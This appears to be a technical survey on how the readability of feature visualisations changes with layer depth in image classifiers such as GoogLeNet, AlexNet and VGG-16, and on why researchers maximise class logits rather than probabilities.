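# Layer depth and the interpretability of feature visualisations

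## How feature visualisation works and what "deepest" and "interpretable" mean

Feature visualisation is a technique for studying neural networks that process images. A researcher chooses one part of a trained network, and a program constructs an image that makes this part respond as strongly as possible. The image gives some idea of what the chosen part responds to. In *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) trace the technique to work by Erhan, Bengio and others, who called it activation maximisation. The paper compares it to a 1950s experiment in which the neuroscientists Hubel and Wiesel showed a cat a series of images, recorded from its visual cortex and found a cell that fired for edges at a particular orientation.

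A network of this kind passes an image through a long sequence of layers. Early layers respond to small, simple patterns and late ones to large, complicated ones. The best-known set of visualisations, which Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) published with their article *Feature Visualization*, covers a network called GoogLeNet. Its images get easier to read with depth, as one might expect, until near the top, where the last convolutional layers give the least readable images. How far this result generalises depends on the meanings of "deepest" and "interpretable", which papers use differently.

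### GoogLeNet, from pixels to class scores

*Going Deeper with Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) describes GoogLeNet, a network built for that year's ImageNet challenge, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 classes after training on about 1.2 million labelled examples. An ensemble of seven versions won. Its top five guesses missed the right class for 6.67% of the test images. Later papers often call the network InceptionV1.

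The input is a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels. A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters across its input. At each position, a filter multiplies the numbers in its window by learned weights, adds them up, replaces a negative total with zero and writes the result into its own grid, called a channel or feature map. Since the filter uses the same weights at every position, its channel detects one kind of pattern anywhere in the image. A neuron is a single position within a channel. A "unit" is whatever part of the network a researcher visualises, usually a whole channel.

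GoogLeNet has a few ordinary convolutional layers followed by nine inception modules. Each module runs 1 × 1, 3 × 3 and 5 × 5 filters in parallel with a pooling branch and joins their outputs into one set of channels. In order of depth, the modules are 3a, 3b, 4a, 4b, 4c, 4d, 4e, 5a and 5b, which many papers call mixed3a to mixed5b. Max-pooling steps before 4a and 5a keep the largest value in each small neighbourhood and move two positions at a time, which halves the width and height of the grid. Towards the top of the network, there are fewer positions and more channels.

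The patch of the input image that can affect a given neuron is its receptive field. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive its width for a network of $L$ layers:

$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

Here $k_l$ is the width of the filter in layer $l$, and $s_i$ is the stride of layer $i$, the number of positions its filter moves at each step. Every stride of two doubles the amount each later filter adds. The last column below gives the formula's result for the filter sizes and strides that Szegedy and colleagues list, using the widest path through each module, which contains the 5 × 5 filter.

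| Module | Grid | Channels | Receptive field, pixels across |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3a | 28 × 28 | 256 | 59 |
| 3b | 28 × 28 | 480 | 91 |
| 4a | 14 × 14 | 512 | 171 |
| 4b | 14 × 14 | 512 | 235 |
| 4c | 14 × 14 | 512 | 299 |
| 4d | 14 × 14 | 528 | 363 |
| 4e | 14 × 14 | 832 | 427 |
| 5a | 7 × 7 | 832 | 587 |
| 5b | 7 × 7 | 1,024 | 715 |

A neuron in layer 3a depends on a patch, called its receptive field, about a quarter as wide as the image. From layer 4b upwards, the receptive field is wider than the image, so a neuron there could in principle respond to a whole object.

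Most of that field has little influence on the neuron. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) point out in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that a pixel near the centre of the field reaches the neuron by many paths through the stacked filters, while a pixel at the edge reaches it by very few. In their simplest case, a one-dimensional network with $n$ layers of two-pixel filters and all weights equal to one, the influence of pixel $t$ is the binomial coefficient $\binom{n}{t}$, which approaches a bell curve as $n$ grows. The width of the curve grows with $\sqrt{n}$ while the theoretical field grows with $n$, so the share of the field with substantial influence shrinks as the network gets deeper. This derivation gives no figure for 5b, because it covers idealised networks and Luo and colleagues found that effective fields grew during training. Still,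 715 pixels is a poor guide to the size of what a 5b neuron responds to.

Above 5b, GoogLeNet averages each of the 1,024 channels over its 49 positions. A linear layer then combines the 1,024 averages into 1,000 raw scores, one for each class. These are the class logits. The softmax function turns them into class probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{a_k}}{\sum_j e^{a_j}}$$

where $a_k$ is the logit of class $k$. During training Szegedy and colleagues also attached two small extra classifiers, to 4a and 4d, in the hope of making features in the middle of the network better at telling classes apart. They removed both afterwards.

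### Making the image

The weights of the network stay fixed throughout. What changes is the image $x$, and the quantity to maximise, the objective, is a number $a(x)$ that the network computes from it. The program fills an image with random noise and runs the network on it to obtain $a(x)$. It then works backwards through the layers to find the gradient, which holds one number for each colour value of each pixel. As *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) explains, that number describes how to change the pixel's colour so as to increase the activation. The program adds a small multiple of the gradient to the image and starts the cycle again:

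$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon \frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

Researchers choose the step size $\epsilon$ by trial and error. The climb ends at a local peak, and there may be a higher one elsewhere. Training a network uses the same method, but it adjusts the weights and keeps the images fixed.

Different objectives give images of different things. Write $h_n[i,j,z]$ for the activation in layer $n$ at position $(i,j)$ of channel $z$. The three objectives for inner layers are then:

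- for a neuron, $h_n[i,j,z]$
- for a channel, $\sum_{i,j} h_n[i,j,z]$
- for a whole layer, $\sum_{i,j,z} h_n[i,j,z]^2$

The whole-layer version is the DeepDream objective. Olah and colleagues used the channel objective for most of their images. It rewards the pattern at every position at once, which suits a texture. In 3a, where each neuron depends on a small patch of the image, it produces a tiling of near-copies. The appendix to *Feature Visualization* advises that from 4c, where the patterns get complicated, it often helps to look at the neuron objective instead. This complicates comparisons across depth, because repeating a pattern across an image works for fur but not for a dog on a leash. In 5b the channel objective adds up activations at 49 positions, each with a theoretical receptive field that covers the entire image. It may therefore favour crowded images in deep layers, whatever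 the units there respond to.

A class logit or a class probability can also serve as the objective, and the choice between them has consequences of its own.

Olah and colleagues argue that optimising an image, rather than searching a dataset for the photographs that activate a unit most, separates what causes the unit's response from what merely accompanies it. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a bird on a branch, which leaves open whether the unit responds to the bird or to the branch. Dataset examples have the advantage of showing a range of things that activate the unit, to varying degrees, whereas optimisation usually gives one extreme case.

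To recover some of that range, Olah and colleagues optimise several images together and add a diversity term to the objective. For each image, they compute how strongly every pair of channels responds at the same positions, and they penalise images with similar results. The diversity term can introduce unrelated details, such as stray eyes, but it corrected at least one misreading. The single image for unit 143 of layer 4a looked like the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. Some of the diverse images had no eyes, which suggested that the unit responds to fur texture. The dataset examples were broadly consistent with this and included a spoon with the colour and texture of dog fur.

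### Noise and the ways of suppressing it

The procedure fails when run exactly as described. Nguyen and colleagues show an image that strongly activates the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, an older network, which labels the image "bell pepper". A person sees high-frequency noise, with colour and brightness changing sharply from one pixel to the next.

Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) note in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* that natural photographs consist mostly of low frequencies, while the gradient often has large high-frequency components. The objective alone does not favour images that resemble photographs, so the search drifts towards patterns not found in them. Olah and colleagues attribute part of this high-frequency noise to strided convolutions and pooling, which create checkerboard patterns in the gradient, though they say they do not fully understand the effect.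 In GoogLeNet, the gradient passes back through three such steps from layer 3a and five from layer 5b. If strides are a main cause, visualisations of deeper units should be more prone to noise. The noise is also closely related to adversarial examples, which are images altered in ways that a person would not notice but that make a network mislabel them.

The oldest remedy is to subtract a penalty, so that the program maximises $a(x) - R(x)$, where $R$ is large for unwanted kinds of image. A common choice for $R$ is total variation, which measures the differences between neighbouring pixels. Blurring the image a little at every step has a similar effect, because blur weakens high frequencies more than low ones. Both methods also suppress real edges, which are also high-frequency features. A bilateral filter, which smooths an image while preserving its edges, does slightly better.

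With random transformations, the program shifts, rotates or rescales the image by a small random amount before each step, so an image can only score well if it activates the unit under all of these changes. A noise pattern that depends on exact alignment with the network's grid stops activating the unit after a shift of a few pixels, while a drawing of an eye still activates it.

The third method applies the gradient steps to the strengths of waves of different frequencies, $z$, instead of to pixel values, and computes the image from them with an inverse Fourier transform, $x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(z)$. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to have similar values, and the Fourier form removes that dependence between variables. Olah and colleagues scale the frequencies so that all carry equal energy, and also remove the correlation between colours, using statistics from the training set. The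 objective and its peaks stay the same, but the direction of steepest ascent changes, and so does the peak that the search is likely to reach. Olah and colleagues were not sure whether this only speeds up the search or also constrains the image, but it still seemed to reduce the noise with all other remedies switched off.

Most images in their article come from 2,560 steps in this colour-corrected Fourier space with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each variable, at a learning rate of 0.05. At every step the program performs the following operations in order:

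1. It pads the image by 16 pixels.
2. It shifts the image by up to 16 pixels.
3. It rescales the image by a factor between 0.95 and 1.05.
4. It rotates the image by up to 5 degrees either way.
5. It shifts the image again, by up to 8 pixels.
6. It crops the padding.

Zhu and Cangelosi still use the same basic design in 2025, with 1,000 steps.

All these remedies bring in assumptions from outside the network. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) argues that hand-designed regularisers may introduce external biases. Olah and colleagues arrange the options on a scale from no constraint to a search of the dataset, with learned priors (models of what natural images look like) towards the strict end. Stricter constraints give more realistic pictures but make it less clear which parts came from the network. An unreadable image of a deep unit therefore reflects both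 the unit and the method used to visualise it.

### Why one would expect clearer images with depth

The expectation predates the GoogLeNet catalogue. *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015) describes a first layer that perhaps detects edges or corners, intermediate layers that respond to components such as a door or a leaf, and a final few layers whose neurons respond to entire buildings or trees. Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017), the blog post that announced the 2017 article, groups sample images under the headings edges, textures, patterns, parts and objects. The textbook chapter *Learned Features* repeats the sequence, with objects and parts of objects in the last convolutional layers.

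Zhu and Cangelosi describe much the same pattern in newer networks. In MobileNet, a small convolutional network, they describe edges and fine textures in blocks 1 to 3, honeycombs, grids and spirals in blocks 5 to 8, and fur, eyes and animal-like figures in blocks 9 to 12. In a vision transformer, which replaces convolution with a mechanism that lets every patch of the image influence every other, they describe growing complexity over layers 1 to 5, which are all shallow. These are the researchers' own descriptions, and they concern what the images contain more than how easily another person could interpret them.

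This account implies clearer pictures only if we also assume that when a unit responds to a whole object, the image that activates it most will show a whole object. Nguyen and colleagues give a reason to doubt this assumption. Even after regularisation, images for the "bell pepper" output often contain several scattered pieces of pepper instead of one pepper. The network may have learned only local cues, such as shiny green skin. Or it may have learned the whole shape, but adding another shiny patch is easier for an optimiser that works pixel by pixel than drawing a coherent vegetable. The usual remedies do little to show which explanation is right, because they mainly correct the local statistics of the image. The account of edges turning into objects could therefore be right about what units respond to even if the images get worse with depth.

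### Which layer is the deepest

In GoogLeNet "deepest" can mean the last convolutional layer, 5b, with its 1,024 channels. It can mean a class logit, or a class probability. These lie close together in the network but make very different targets. Because only averaging and a linear layer separate 5b from the logits, the logit of class $k$ is

$$a_k = b_k + \sum_{z} w_{kz}\,\bar{h}_{5b}[z]$$

where $\bar{h}_{5b}[z]$ is the mean activation of channel $z$ in 5b, and $w_{kz}$ and $b_k$ are learned constants. Each $\bar{h}_{5b}[z]$ is exactly what the channel objective maximises, up to a constant factor. So a logit is a weighted mixture of 5b channels, and if the mixtures gave readable images where the single channels did not, distance from the input could hardly be the explanation. A class probability adds a dependence on the other 999 logits, and an optimiser can raise it by lowering those.

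Other networks are structured differently. CaffeNet has three fully connected layers, fc6, fc7 and fc8, above its last convolutional layer, and the images that Nguyen and colleagues use to compare seven methods all target its class outputs. According to Zhu and Cangelosi, most earlier work concentrated on output units in this way. A claim from that literature that deep units yield recognisable images may well apply only to class outputs, not to channels like those of 5b.

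### Four senses of "interpretable"

Later sections keep four senses of the word apart, because evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

In one sense, an image is interpretable if a person recognises something in it. Researchers judge this when they look through a catalogue of visualisations, and it is only loosely related to the quantity that the optimiser maximises. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applied feature visualisation to a model that predicts brain responses. For a region associated with faces, the run with the highest activation did not produce the cleanest face, and the paper recommends choosing representative images by eye.

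A unit, as opposed to its image, can be called interpretable if it has one meaning that a person can name. Network Dissection, a method described in *Learned Features*, tests this without synthetic images. It compares the regions of photographs where a channel is most active with regions that people have labelled "dog" or "striped", and counts the channel as a detector if the overlap passes a threshold. A polysemantic unit, which responds strongly to several unrelated things, is less interpretable in this sense even when its images are easy to read. Olah and colleagues found one in layer 4e whose images show cats, foxes and cars.

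In the third sense, an image is interpretable if it lets a person predict how the unit will respond to new pictures. Borowski (2020) measured this in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* and found 82% accuracy with synthetic images, where guessing would give 50%. An image might pass this test without depicting anything nameable, if its colours and textures were enough to predict the response.

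Last, an image can be faithful to what the unit does on real photographs. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) examines whether feature visualisations are reliable in this sense. The dog's head from layer 4a was recognisable but misleading about its unit. The TRIBE v2 paper raises a more general concern about its own images: gradient ascent finds patterns that exceed anything in the natural distribution, and a unit's behaviour at that extreme may be a poor guide to its behaviour on ordinary pictures.

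## What researchers saw when they looked through the layers

The simplest way to find out whether visualisations get clearer with depth is to look at many of them in layer order. The appendix to *Feature Visualization*, by Olah and colleagues, shows every channel of GoogLeNet from layer 3a to layer 5b, with a few sentences of comment on each layer. The claim that the last convolutional layers give the least readable images is based on those comments.

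### GoogLeNet, layer by layer

Olah and colleagues saw textures in layers 3a and 3b, with those in 3b more complicated but still very local. Complexity rose sharply in 4a, just after a pooling step, and parts of objects, such as dog eyes, first appeared. In 4b the images also began to include surroundings. For example, one unit responds to trees in front of sky and ground.

The researchers recommend layer 4c to newcomers. It has many wheel detectors, units for houses and palm trees, and units that respond to dogs only when the dogs are on a leash.

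The comments are more guarded from 4d onwards. Some units in 4d respond to something as specific as one kind of animal snout, but others respond to several unrelated things, and Olah and colleagues advise checking the diverse images and the dataset examples before deciding what a unit does. In 4e, many units distinguish animal species or respond to several things that usually look alike. One responds to both sombreros and satellite dishes, and another to turtle shells and, less predictably, fretted instruments. The difficulty in these two layers comes more from the units than from the images, since even a clear image of a turtle shell would not show that the unit also responds to fretted instruments.

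Olah and colleagues found the images in layer 5a harder to interpret, although the concepts behind them were "often still quite specific": candles, balls, brass instruments and traffic lights. Unit 9 of this layer responds to several kinds of ball, but it took a set of diverse images to show the variety. In 5b the images become "mostly nonsensical collages". A reader can sometimes still identify a subject, but usually only by using both diverse images and dataset examples, and the units no longer seem to represent particularly meaningful ideas.

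The images therefore become unclear at an earlier layer than the units' meanings do. A 5a unit often has a meaning that a person can name but an image that fails to convey it, so the problem lies at least partly in how the image is made, and a better method could help. In 5b, both the image and the meaning are unclear, and a better method might only produce tidier images of something that has no name.

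The channel objective, with its possible bias towards crowded images, may have contributed to the collages. It is a less likely reason for the missing meaning. Olah and colleagues had dataset examples to consult, and the contents of a photograph do not depend on how an optimiser fills a canvas. (They may still have judged 5b units more harshly than they deserved, if the bad images coloured their reading of the photographs.)

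### Better reports from smaller networks

Researchers who studied the last convolutional layer a few years earlier were more positive. They mostly worked with AlexNet, the network that set the ImageNet record in 2012, or close variants of it. These networks have five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones.

Zeiler and Fergus (2014), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, ran photographs through a network of this type instead of optimising images. They picked one strong activation in the layer of interest, set all the others in that layer to zero, and sent the remaining activation back down to the pixels by applying the network's filters in reverse. Max-pooling discards the position of the largest value, so they recorded those positions on the way up and restored them on the way down. For a random subset of channels, they printed the results for the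 nine strongest activations in each.

Researchers saw corners and combinations of edge and colour in layer 2, textures such as mesh in layer 3, and dog faces and birds' legs in layer 4. In layer 5, the last convolutional layer, they saw entire objects in varying poses, including keyboards and dogs. The nine photographs for one layer 5 channel seemed to have little in common until the projections showed that the channel was responding to the grass in the background.

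This is good evidence that deep channels can respond to whole objects, but weak evidence about feature visualisation. The recorded positions belong to one particular photograph, so the projection resembles a piece of that photograph, as Zeiler and Fergus point out. If a dog in layer 5 has its head attached to its body, that arrangement comes from the photograph.

In *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015) optimised images for every layer of a network nearly identical to AlexNet. They found detectors for text, flowers, fruit and faces in the fourth and fifth convolutional layers (conv4 and conv5), although ImageNet has no class for faces or text. As a check, they also used a program that displayed the activations live while someone moved objects in front of a webcam, which Olah and colleagues did not report doing. Channel 151 of conv5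 responded to human faces, a cat's face and, in a photograph, lions' faces.

An optimised image from the last convolutional layer can be useful, as channel 2 of conv5 shows. The nine photographs that activated the channel most all showed dog faces. On webcam input, the channel also responded to flowers on a blanket. The optimised images partly show this response, but the nine photographs give no hint of it. Yosinski and colleagues concluded that channels in the later convolutional layers tend to correspond to natural parts such as wheels and faces, though not all do.

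Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015), in *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images*, had a different impression of similar networks. They optimised images for AlexNet and VGG-M, which each have five convolutional layers, and for VGG-16, which has thirteen. The patterns got more complex with depth in all three. Some in conv5 of VGG-M suggested objects or parts of objects, but Mahendran and Vedaldi found it hard to give them a clear meaning. AlexNet's results were similar but blurrier.

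The two groups used different regularisers, so their images differed. They also chose their examples differently. Yosinski and colleagues hand-picked the images in their main figure for diversity and interpretability, and put one image for every convolutional channel in a supplement. Mahendran and Vedaldi printed the first few channels of each layer and wrote that they preferred to avoid hand-picking, naming the work of Yosinski and colleagues as the contrast. In the same year, researchers looking at very similar units in AlexNet already disagreed about whether conv5 was readable. Later experiments with volunteers measured how much selection matters by comparing hand-picked channels with random ones.

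### Øygard's comparison and the guessing hypothesis

In *Peeking inside Convnets* (2016), Audun Øygard applied the same method to a shallow network and two deeper ones. He started from a random image, used gradient ascent to increase a channel's activation at one position, and blurred the image between steps, reducing the blur as he went.

The shallow network was VGG-S, with five convolutional layers. Many of the 512 units in the fifth gave images of things he could name, such as pitched roofs, ship masts, collars and brass instruments. He counted around 50 units that detect something to do with dogs and only one that clearly detects cats. Some images made sense only after he looked at the photographs that activated the unit, which showed grids or out-of-focus backgrounds.

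The images from VGG-16 and GoogLeNet were worse. The VGG-16 images were much harder to interpret, though he could make out some kind of dog, a theatre and a brass instrument. The GoogLeNet images had more detail but looked "psychedelic and unreal". The centre of each image generally seemed to represent the unit well, while the edges were filled with random details.

Øygard suggested a reason. To detect a dog, a network has to respond in the same way to dogs in different poses, under different light and partly hidden behind other things, so each layer discards some information about these differences. Optimisation works in the other direction, and has to fill in details such as pose and lighting that the unit does not specify. This happens at every layer on the way down, and the details filled in for one layer may not agree with those for the next. Øygard called this mismatch "structural noise".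 It might be minor over five layers, but over many more it could overwhelm what the unit does specify.

He presented this as a hypothesis that needed more investigation, and did not test it. His comparison also supports the hypothesis less than it first appears to, because the GoogLeNet units he showed come from 4c, the layer Olah and colleagues recommended above all others a year later. The network and the layer were the same, so the difference must come from the method, the choice of units or the standards of the people looking. The random details at the edges may simply reflect how little those pixels influence a single neuron.

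Taken literally, the hypothesis also predicts that images should get steadily worse from 3a upwards, but in GoogLeNet they improve as far as 4c. The hypothesis could still hold if units respond to more nameable things with depth while noise accumulates, so that readability peaks at an intermediate layer. This fits 5a rather well, since its concepts are specific and its images are poor, but it would fit a peak at any other layer just as well. A real test would have to change the number of layers while keeping what the units respond to roughly the same.

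*Feature Purification* (2020) describes nearly the reverse of that test, keeping the number of layers fixed and changing the training. Plain optimisation usually gives meaningless images even slightly above the bottom of a network, and it did so in a normally trained ResNet-34, which has 34 layers. In a ResNet-34 trained to withstand adversarial examples, the same method gave visually meaningful images of deep layers. Both versions have the same number of layers to work back through, so depth alone cannot ruin an image. The paper attributes the unreadable images to dense, visually meaningless mixtures that build up in the weights during ordinary training and that robust training removes. Øygard's account could still hold if robust training also changes which details a layer discards, but it would then have to include the effect of training as well as depth.

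Some evidence suggests that the method is harder to apply to deeper networks. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, call it common knowledge that deeper models need more and larger random transformations. They report that the 2017 recipe fails on modern architectures such as ResNet50V2 and the vision transformer, however many transformations are applied. But this compares whole networks, and the newer ones differ from GoogLeNet in many ways besides depth.

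### Depth, distance from the output, or architecture

Between 4c and 5b, the number of convolutional layers below the unit increases, the number of learned layers between the unit and the class scores decreases, and the grid of positions becomes coarser. Because these changes happen together, researchers cannot separate their effects using GoogLeNet alone, but the other networks help a little.

Chollet (2016), in *How convolutional neural networks see the world*, made images for the channels of VGG-16 with just 20 steps of gradient ascent and no penalty on noise. In the last two convolutional layers he began to recognise textures, such as feathers and eyes, from objects in the training set.

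The table compares six layers. Its counts follow the longest path through each network, and its receptive fields come from Araujo and colleagues' formula.

| Layer | Convolutional layers up to this point | Learned layers above | Receptive field, pixels across | What observers reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 5 of the network used by Zeiler and Fergus | 5 | 3 | 139 | Entire objects (projected from photographs) |
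| GoogLeNet 3a | 5 | 17 | 59 | Local textures |
| VGG-16, last convolutional layer | 13 | 3 | 196 | Textures of objects, such as feathers (Chollet) |
| GoogLeNet 4c | 13 | 9 | 299 | Wheels, houses, dogs on leashes |
| GoogLeNet 5a | 19 | 3 | 587 | Hard to read, concepts often specific |
| GoogLeNet 5b | 21 | 1 | 715 | Mostly collages |

Absolute depth does not explain well what the visualisations show. At the fifth convolutional layer, one network has channels for entire dogs, while the other has local textures. Receptive field size explains more, at least in the lower half of GoogLeNet. Layer 5 of the smaller network has a receptive field of 139 pixels, which places it between GoogLeNet's 3b and 4a, and parts of objects first appear in 4a. Mahendran and Vedaldi found a similar correspondence by eye. Conv5 in AlexNet and VGG-M looked to them about as complex as the tenth and eleventh convolutional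 layers of VGG-16, and the last two layers of VGG-16 looked more complex still.

This removes most of the apparent conflict between the favourable reports on AlexNet and the unfavourable one on 5b. AlexNet's last convolutional layer probably corresponds to a layer near the middle of GoogLeNet, where the images are also good.

Closeness to the output is consistent with the results for GoogLeNet, where the images deteriorate over the final few layers, but it fits the other networks less well. Three of the layers in the table each have three learned layers above them, yet the reported images range from entire objects to ones that are hard to read. The class outputs also count against this explanation. No units are closer to the output, yet Yosinski and colleagues reported that one could guess the class in nearly every case from sets of images for an output unit of their network.

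Architecture may matter more than either. In AlexNet and VGG-16, two hidden fully connected layers follow the last convolution and can still combine parts into classes. GoogLeNet has no hidden layer after 5b. Its logits are weighted mixtures of 5b channels, and a channel can be useful in a mixture without standing for any one thing. If this explanation is right, the layer comparable to 5b in AlexNet is a fully connected layer, not conv5. Yosinski and colleagues saw a large jump in the variety of images for a single unit between conv5 and the first fully connected layer, but this is suggestive at best. Testing the idea would require images of 5b and of AlexNet's hidden fully connected layers made with the same method.

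### The limits of looking

Olah and colleagues knew which layer they were commenting on, and nobody rated the GoogLeNet images blind. They gave no counts, so their judgements are no more precise than "mostly" and "often". The appendix shows every channel, so a sceptical reader can check all 1,024 in 5b, but the researchers chose the captioned examples that introduce most layers.

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) used GoogLeNet because its neurons "seem unusually semantically meaningful", for reasons the researchers were still investigating. The clarity of the middle layers may therefore be partly peculiar to GoogLeNet, and the drop after them may look steeper than it would in other networks. OpenAI has since built Microscope, a website with visualisations of every neuron in several commonly studied vision models, so anyone can look for the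 same pattern in other networks, though they would still be judging by eye.

The optimiser's settings are a more serious worry. Yosinski and colleagues tried 300 random combinations of settings and kept four after reviewing the resulting images. Olah and colleagues concede in *Feature Visualization* that such settings made it hard to make a really fair comparison between two ways of optimising. Comparisons between layers face the same difficulty if the same settings suit some depths better than others.

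One small study provides some evidence that this happens. Mahendran and Vedaldi asked 13 people unfamiliar with the research to choose the more interpretable of two images. The images were reconstructions of photographs from the activations in four layers of AlexNet, made with no, weak or strong regularisation. Some regularisation was always better than none, and strong regularisation was highly desirable for very deep layers. Reconstructing a photograph is a different task from maximising one channel, but if the result carries over, using the same recipe from 3a to 5b puts 5b at a disadvantage. Comparisons between networks have the same weakness. Nguyen and colleagues wrote in 2019 that such comparisons would require a robust method that gives faithful, interpretable images for different architectures.

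In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Morcos and Leavitt argue more broadly that the field relies too much on methods that build intuition from individual examples, and that in some cases this has already produced illusory progress. The study of single neurons is one of their two case studies. Their criticism applies to the favourable judgement of 4c as much as to the unfavourable judgement of 5b. People are least inclined to question readable images, yet *Don't trust your eyes* reports that ordinary networks process feature visualisations very differently from natural images. A wheel drawn for a 4c unit may be easy to recognise and still activate that unit through a different path in the network from a photograph of a wheel.

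## Visualising a class: logits against probabilities

GoogLeNet's class outputs come just after layer 5b, whose visualisations are mostly collages. Unlike a 5b channel, a class output has a subject known from the training labels. Visualising it still requires choosing whether to maximise the class logit, the class probability or the logarithm of that probability. The same image maximises the probability and the log-probability, but the two objectives give the optimiser gradients of very different sizes. The image that maximises the logit may be a different one.

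### Three objectives and their gradients

The image affects each objective only through the logits, so the calculation starts with each objective's derivative with respect to a single logit $a_j$. For the logit objective $a_k$, where $k$ is the target class, this derivative is $[j=k]$, which equals one if $j=k$ and zero otherwise.

The class probability is $p_k = e^{a_k}/S$, where $S = \sum_i e^{a_i}$. The quotient rule gives two cases:

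$$\frac{\partial p_k}{\partial a_k} = \frac{e^{a_k}S - e^{a_k}e^{a_k}}{S^2} = p_k(1-p_k), \qquad \frac{\partial p_k}{\partial a_j} = -\frac{e^{a_k}e^{a_j}}{S^2} = -p_k p_j \quad (j \neq k)$$

Together they make $p_k([j=k] - p_j)$. Taking the logarithm of the probability gives

$$\log p_k = a_k - \log \sum_i e^{a_i}$$

The last term, called LogSumExp, is close to the largest logit when that logit is much larger than the others. Its derivative with respect to $a_j$ is $p_j$, so the derivative of the log-probability is $[j=k] - p_j$.

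The chain rule then carries these results back to the image $x$:

$$\frac{\partial \log p_k}{\partial x} = \frac{\partial a_k}{\partial x} - \sum_j p_j \frac{\partial a_j}{\partial x}, \qquad \frac{\partial p_k}{\partial x} = p_k \frac{\partial \log p_k}{\partial x}$$

At any image, the probability's gradient therefore points in the same direction as the log-probability's but is $p_k$ times as long. The logit's gradient lacks the sum over all classes, so it can point in a different direction.

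### Why researchers chose logits

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, made what they believed were the first images of this kind for an ImageNet classifier, a network similar to AlexNet. They started from an image of zeros and maximised $a_k - \lambda \lVert x \rVert^2$, the class logit minus a penalty that keeps pixel values small. They then added the average training image to the result. They chose the logit because an optimiser can raise a class probability by lowering the scores of the other classes. They also tried maximising the probability and found the results "not visually prominent", which they took as confirmation of this reasoning. They published no images or numbers from that trial.

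Olah and colleagues also preferred logits in *Feature Visualization* because, in their experience, logits gave images of better visual quality. They call Simonyan and colleagues' reason the standard explanation and add an alternative, that the softmax function may be hard to optimise through. Zhu and Cangelosi still used logits in 2025, and pointed out that a high probability does not imply a large logit, since the other logits may be small.

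The tutorial *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) instead maximises the log-probability, with the same penalty on pixel values. It describes the resulting images as often unnatural and mostly grey, with a few edges and patches of colour.

A network with three classes illustrates the standard explanation. Suppose an image gives the logits (0, 0, 0), so each class has a probability of one third. If the optimiser changes the image until the logits are (5, 0, 0), the first class has a probability of $e^5/(e^5+2)$, or about 0.987. Logits of (0, −5, −5) give it the same probability, $1/(1+2e^{-5})$. In this second case the optimiser has only removed evidence for the other classes. The logit objective is 5 in the first case and 0 in the second, but it is also 5 for logits of (5, 5, 5), where each class again has a probability of one third.

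### What a logit means on its own

The triples (5, 0, 0) and (0, −5, −5) give the same probabilities because adding a constant, here 5, to every logit does not change the softmax output. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, extend this to any function $g(x)$ of the image. Adding $g(x)$ to every logit leaves the probabilities and the training loss unchanged but adds $\partial g/\partial x$ to each logit's gradient. They conclude that a logit and its gradient are meaningless on their own.

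In GoogLeNet, someone could add the same large number to the weight on one 5b channel for all 1,000 classes. The network would classify every photograph as before, but the logit images for all classes would fill with that channel's preferred pattern. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates a similar alteration with heatmaps, which mark the parts of a photograph that influenced an output. The alteration made the logits depend strongly on one corner of the last pooling layer. Heatmaps computed from logits then highlighted the upper left corner of the photograph, while those computed from probabilities stayed the same.

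Ordinary training does not produce such a network. The usual training loss is $-\log p_c$, where $c$ is the correct class, and its derivative with respect to $a_j$ is $p_j - [j=c]$. These derivatives sum to zero over all classes, so plain gradient descent leaves the average of the last layer's 1,000 weight vectors at its small, random initial value. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, shrinks this average further. The average logit therefore stays close to zero for nearly any image.

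This weakens the three-class example, because a network whose logits average zero cannot produce (5, 0, 0) or (0, −5, −5). Subtracting the average turns both into (3.3, −1.7, −1.7), so raising the class's logit is the same change as lowering all its rivals' logits equally. The standard explanation can apply only when the optimiser lowers some rivals much more than others.

### Small gradients and strong rivals

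The alternative explanation is about the size of the gradient. The table shows a network with 1,000 classes as the target's logit rises and the logits of the other 999 classes stay at zero. The last three columns give the derivative of each objective with respect to the target's logit.

| Target's logit | Target's probability | Logit objective | Probability objective | Log-probability objective |
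|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| 5 | 0.129 | 1 | 0.113 | 0.871 |
| 6.9 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.957 | 1 | 0.042 | 0.043 |
| 15 | 0.9997 | 1 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |

With a fixed step size, an optimiser that maximises the probability hardly moves at first, speeds up around a probability of one half and almost stops as the probability approaches one. The start can be even slower than in the table, because a noise image may not give equal logits. If another class begins with a logit of 10, the target's probability is about 0.00004. Maximising the log probability fixes the slow start, but the optimiser still slows down near the end.

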